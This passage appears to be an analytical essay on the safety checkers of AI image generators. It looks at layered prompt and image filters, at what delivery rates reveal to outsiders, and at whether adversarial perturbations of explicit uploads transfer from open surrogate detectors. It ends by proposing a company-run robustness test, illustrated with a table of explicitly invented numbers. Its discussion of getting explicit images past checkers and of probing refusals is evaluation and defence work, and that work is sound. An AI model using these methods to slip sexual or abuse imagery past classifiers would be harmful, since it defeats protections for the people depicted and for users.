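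Some of the perturbation may survive in the generated image. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card lists as a limitation that the generator infrequently copies parts of the user's picture into the result. A small edit that leaves most of a photograph unchanged might also preserve some of the perturbation. In general, though, an explicit upload has to get past the safety model twice, and the perturbation helps mainly with the first check.

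The layered design protects editing less than it appears to, because the text prompt may be harmless even when the attached photograph is explicit. If the prompt asks for a wall to be a different colour, for example, only the image checker can detect the explicit content. OpenAI analyses the picture and prompt together, but this still depends on recognising what is in the picture.

An attacker might also care more about whether the checker approves an upload than about the edited image. If a generator refuses the original photograph but accepts an altered version, the attacker has learned something about the safety model, even if the output is useless. OpenAI uses the same model to check uploads and finished pictures, so a weakness found in the upload check probably exists in the output check too, where the attacker has much less control over the pixels.

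### Why delivered images don't reveal the checker

Suppose an outsider sends 1,000 requests for forbidden images and receives 120 images, a delivery rate of 12%. If the generator draws whatever reaches it, that rate is the share of requests that pass the prompt stage multiplied by the share of images that pass the image stage. The rate is 12% if the prompt stage passes 30% and the image stage passes 40%, but also if they pass 15% and 80%. The outsider can't distinguish these cases, even though the image checker misses twice as large a share of the unsafe images it sees in the second case.

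Repeating the same requests with altered uploads gives slightly more information. If delivery rises from 12% to 18%, and the alteration affects only the image stage, that stage now passes 1.5 times as many pictures. This is possible under the first explanation, where the stage's pass rate would rise from 40% to 60%, but not under the second, where it would have to rise from 80% to 120%. The outsider still knows only that the pass rate was at most two-thirds before the alteration. The calculation fails if the service analyses prompts and uploads together, as OpenAI now does, or if the alteration changes what the generator draws.

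The generator also doesn't always draw what the user requested. A user who asks for gore and receives a picture of a thunderstorm may count it as an image that got past the checker, even though there was nothing to block. If the service withholds an image, the user can't see whether it was unsafe. A fast refusal may mean that the service stopped the request before drawing anything, but server load also affects the delay.

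A company can avoid these problems by recording each stage separately, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0. It used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, had an AI grader judge each result ten times, and then worked out which violating images the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught. The last three rows below are calculated from the published counts. "Thinking" mode, unlike "instant" mode, lets the model reason and use tools before drawing.

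| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images missed by the prompt layer | 156 | 242 |
| Of those, also missed by the image layer | 27 (17.3%) | 58 (24.0%) |
| Unsafe images left, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

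The image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images in instant mode and 23.1% in thinking mode. The two modes are equally safe in the last row, which is roughly what an outsider could measure by sending the same prompts and counting unsafe images. The final results match because the thinking model produced far fewer violating images. It may also have avoided the most blatant violations, which would leave the image layer with subtler ones to check.

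The instant-mode figures give another reason to separate the stages. The image layer missed 12.7% of all 685 violating images, but in a live service it would check only those whose prompts had passed, and it missed 17.3% of those 156. Requests that are hard to recognise from the text seem to produce images that are somewhat harder to recognise too, so multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates would understate the system's combined miss rate. In thinking mode, the two layers' miss rates were almost unrelated.

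These counts also give an upper bound on how many violating images a failed image checker could have let through in that test. If it had passed every picture, 156 violating images (5.0% of everything generated) would have got through in instant mode instead of 27, and 242 (3.5%) in thinking mode instead of 58. The prompt layer would have stopped the rest, but it might stop very little when a user uploads an explicit image with a harmless instruction.

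OpenAI's 685 unsafe pictures leave out any that the AI grader failed to recognise. If the safety model tends to miss the same pictures, its true detection rate is below 87.3%. The table doesn't show how many harmless pictures the layers would have blocked, so the detection rate may be high partly because the layers are strict. All the attacks were written prompts, and neither the Images 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card includes a test with perturbed pictures.

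The newer card is less useful for this purpose because OpenAI combined the layers' results. For Sunburst, one of the two versions of Images 2.5, 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to an unsafe image shown to the user. A block could have happened at any stage, so these numbers are consistent with many different image checkers.

The breakdown by subject is new. Among prompts that didn't lead to a safe image, Sunburst's safeguards stopped 99.4% of the sexual ones and 78% of those about wrongdoing. The prompt layer could explain this gap just as well as an image checker that recognises nudity much better than crime. The samples are also small. The percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193. If that was the sample size, the fall in unsafe images from 2.07% under Images 2.0 to 0.52% under Sunburst was from four images to one. OpenAI found no statistically significant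 difference in the share of unsafe images shown in this or any other category.

### What stands in the way of a direct test

The obvious way to test a generator from outside is to repeatedly upload slightly different versions of forbidden pictures, but to the company this looks the same as an attack. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and an account ban can end a study halfway through. OpenAI says it suspends some accounts when it detects continuing patterns of biological misuse, and Runway threatens a permanent ban for any violation of its rules on sexual content involving children.

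Sexual images also bring legal risks. Possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries, with few or no exceptions for research, so an outside academic can't just assemble a test set in the category where failures matter most. Photographs of consenting adults are safer to use, but a classifier can misjudge someone's age. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says the company runs a CSAM classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, on content uploaded to its products, and that its child safety team reports the CSAM it finds. A researcher who uploads hundreds of distorted nude photographs therefore risks triggering a false alarm.

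In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for independent AI research, under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. This would address terms of service but wouldn't override criminal law, and a researcher with a protected account would still see only whether each picture was delivered or withheld.

Controlled access to the checker itself would help more, and companies already offer something similar for another purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new CSAM detection tool on 16 November 2026, free to approved organisations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations first need a way to review what the classifier flags and to send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited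 Children, the American clearing house for such cases. ROOST makes free software that does both. The scheme is for platforms that want to detect abuse material, and approval to run the detector doesn't include permission to attack it. But it shows that a company can give vetted outsiders access to a sensitive classifier without releasing it to everyone.

Changes to the service also complicate testing. OpenAI published the Images 2.0 card on 21 April 2026 and had moved to Images 2.6 by 4 November. On 16 November, Google began to replace the model behind its Google Pics editor with Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that the change could take up to three days to reach everyone. A test on 17 November might have used the old model for one account and the new one for another.

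Those changes to the generator were announced, but a company can also retrain the checker without renaming the generator, and OpenAI says it has "continuously improved" its safety model. If a researcher sends clean images one week and perturbed ones the next, and the company updates the checker in between, the difference in pass rates reflects both the perturbation and the update. Alternating clean and perturbed images would reduce this problem but not remove it, because outsiders may not know that the checker has changed.

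Without scores, users also cannot tell when an attack nearly worked. If a perturbation lowers a picture's unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.55 and the cut-off is 0.5, the user sees a refusal both times. A company that saw the scores would know that a slightly stronger attack would probably work.

### A test that a company could run

A company has its checker's weights, so it could run a modest experiment to find out whether adversarial images made against open detectors also fool its own checker. It would feed the images directly to the checker, bypassing the prompt filter and generator. An authorised auditor could run the same experiment on the company's computers without taking any images away.

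The starting set should contain unsafe pictures that the checker flags, sorted by category, with enough different photographs in each category. The 598 violating images that OpenAI's image layer caught in instant mode would make a set of reasonable size. If 5% of them passed after alteration, the margin of error would be a little under two percentage points. Ten photographs with sixty variations each would give a much less certain estimate.

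Each picture would then go through in five forms. Four of them answer the question about transfer: unaltered, with random noise, with a perturbation from one open detector, and with a perturbation from an ensemble. Because the company has the weights, it can add a full-access perturbation of the same size. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Version of each picture | Passed by the checker | Median unsafe score |
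|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, sent again | 1% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 2% | 0.96 |
| Perturbation from one surrogate | 6% | 0.88 |
| Perturbation from an ensemble | 24% | 0.71 |
| Perturbation with full access | 97% | 0.04 |

Resending the unaltered pictures matters because a reasoning model's verdict on the same picture may vary. Here, that variation accounts for 1%. Noise adds one more point, and the ensemble adds 22 points beyond noise. The single surrogate adds only four points, but it also lowers the median score, which a count of passes would not show.

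The full-access row helps to interpret a low transfer rate. In this example, the checker withstands most perturbations from the single surrogate only because it differs from that surrogate, so an attacker who found a closer match could get far more pictures through. If a strong full-access attack had got only 8% of the pictures through, the checker itself would appear robust. PGD's weak results on LLaVA are a reason to check that the attack is strong before drawing that conclusion.

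The same text should accompany all five versions of each picture. Otherwise, a checker that takes intent into account could flag a perturbed photograph because of a suspicious request, making the perturbation look less effective than it was. Running the whole test once with a neutral editing instruction and once with one that reveals the intent would show how much the text contributes. The company should also apply its usual resizing and compression, and keep the checker and its cut-offs fixed throughout the test. Recording only the generator's name would not show whether the checker or its cut-offs had changed.

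Uploads and generated pictures should be tested separately, even if one model checks both. The upload test reproduces what an attacker can do. Users can't easily exploit a weakness in the check on generated pictures through the normal interface, so a high pass rate there would be less urgent.

A company that picks its own surrogate models has an incentive to pick weak ones, so an auditor should choose the surrogates and attack methods before seeing any results. The surrogates should include both CLIP-based models and models unrelated to CLIP. If the company then publishes the pass rates, the number of images and the checker's version, outsiders can judge the result without receiving the altered images or the settings used to make them.
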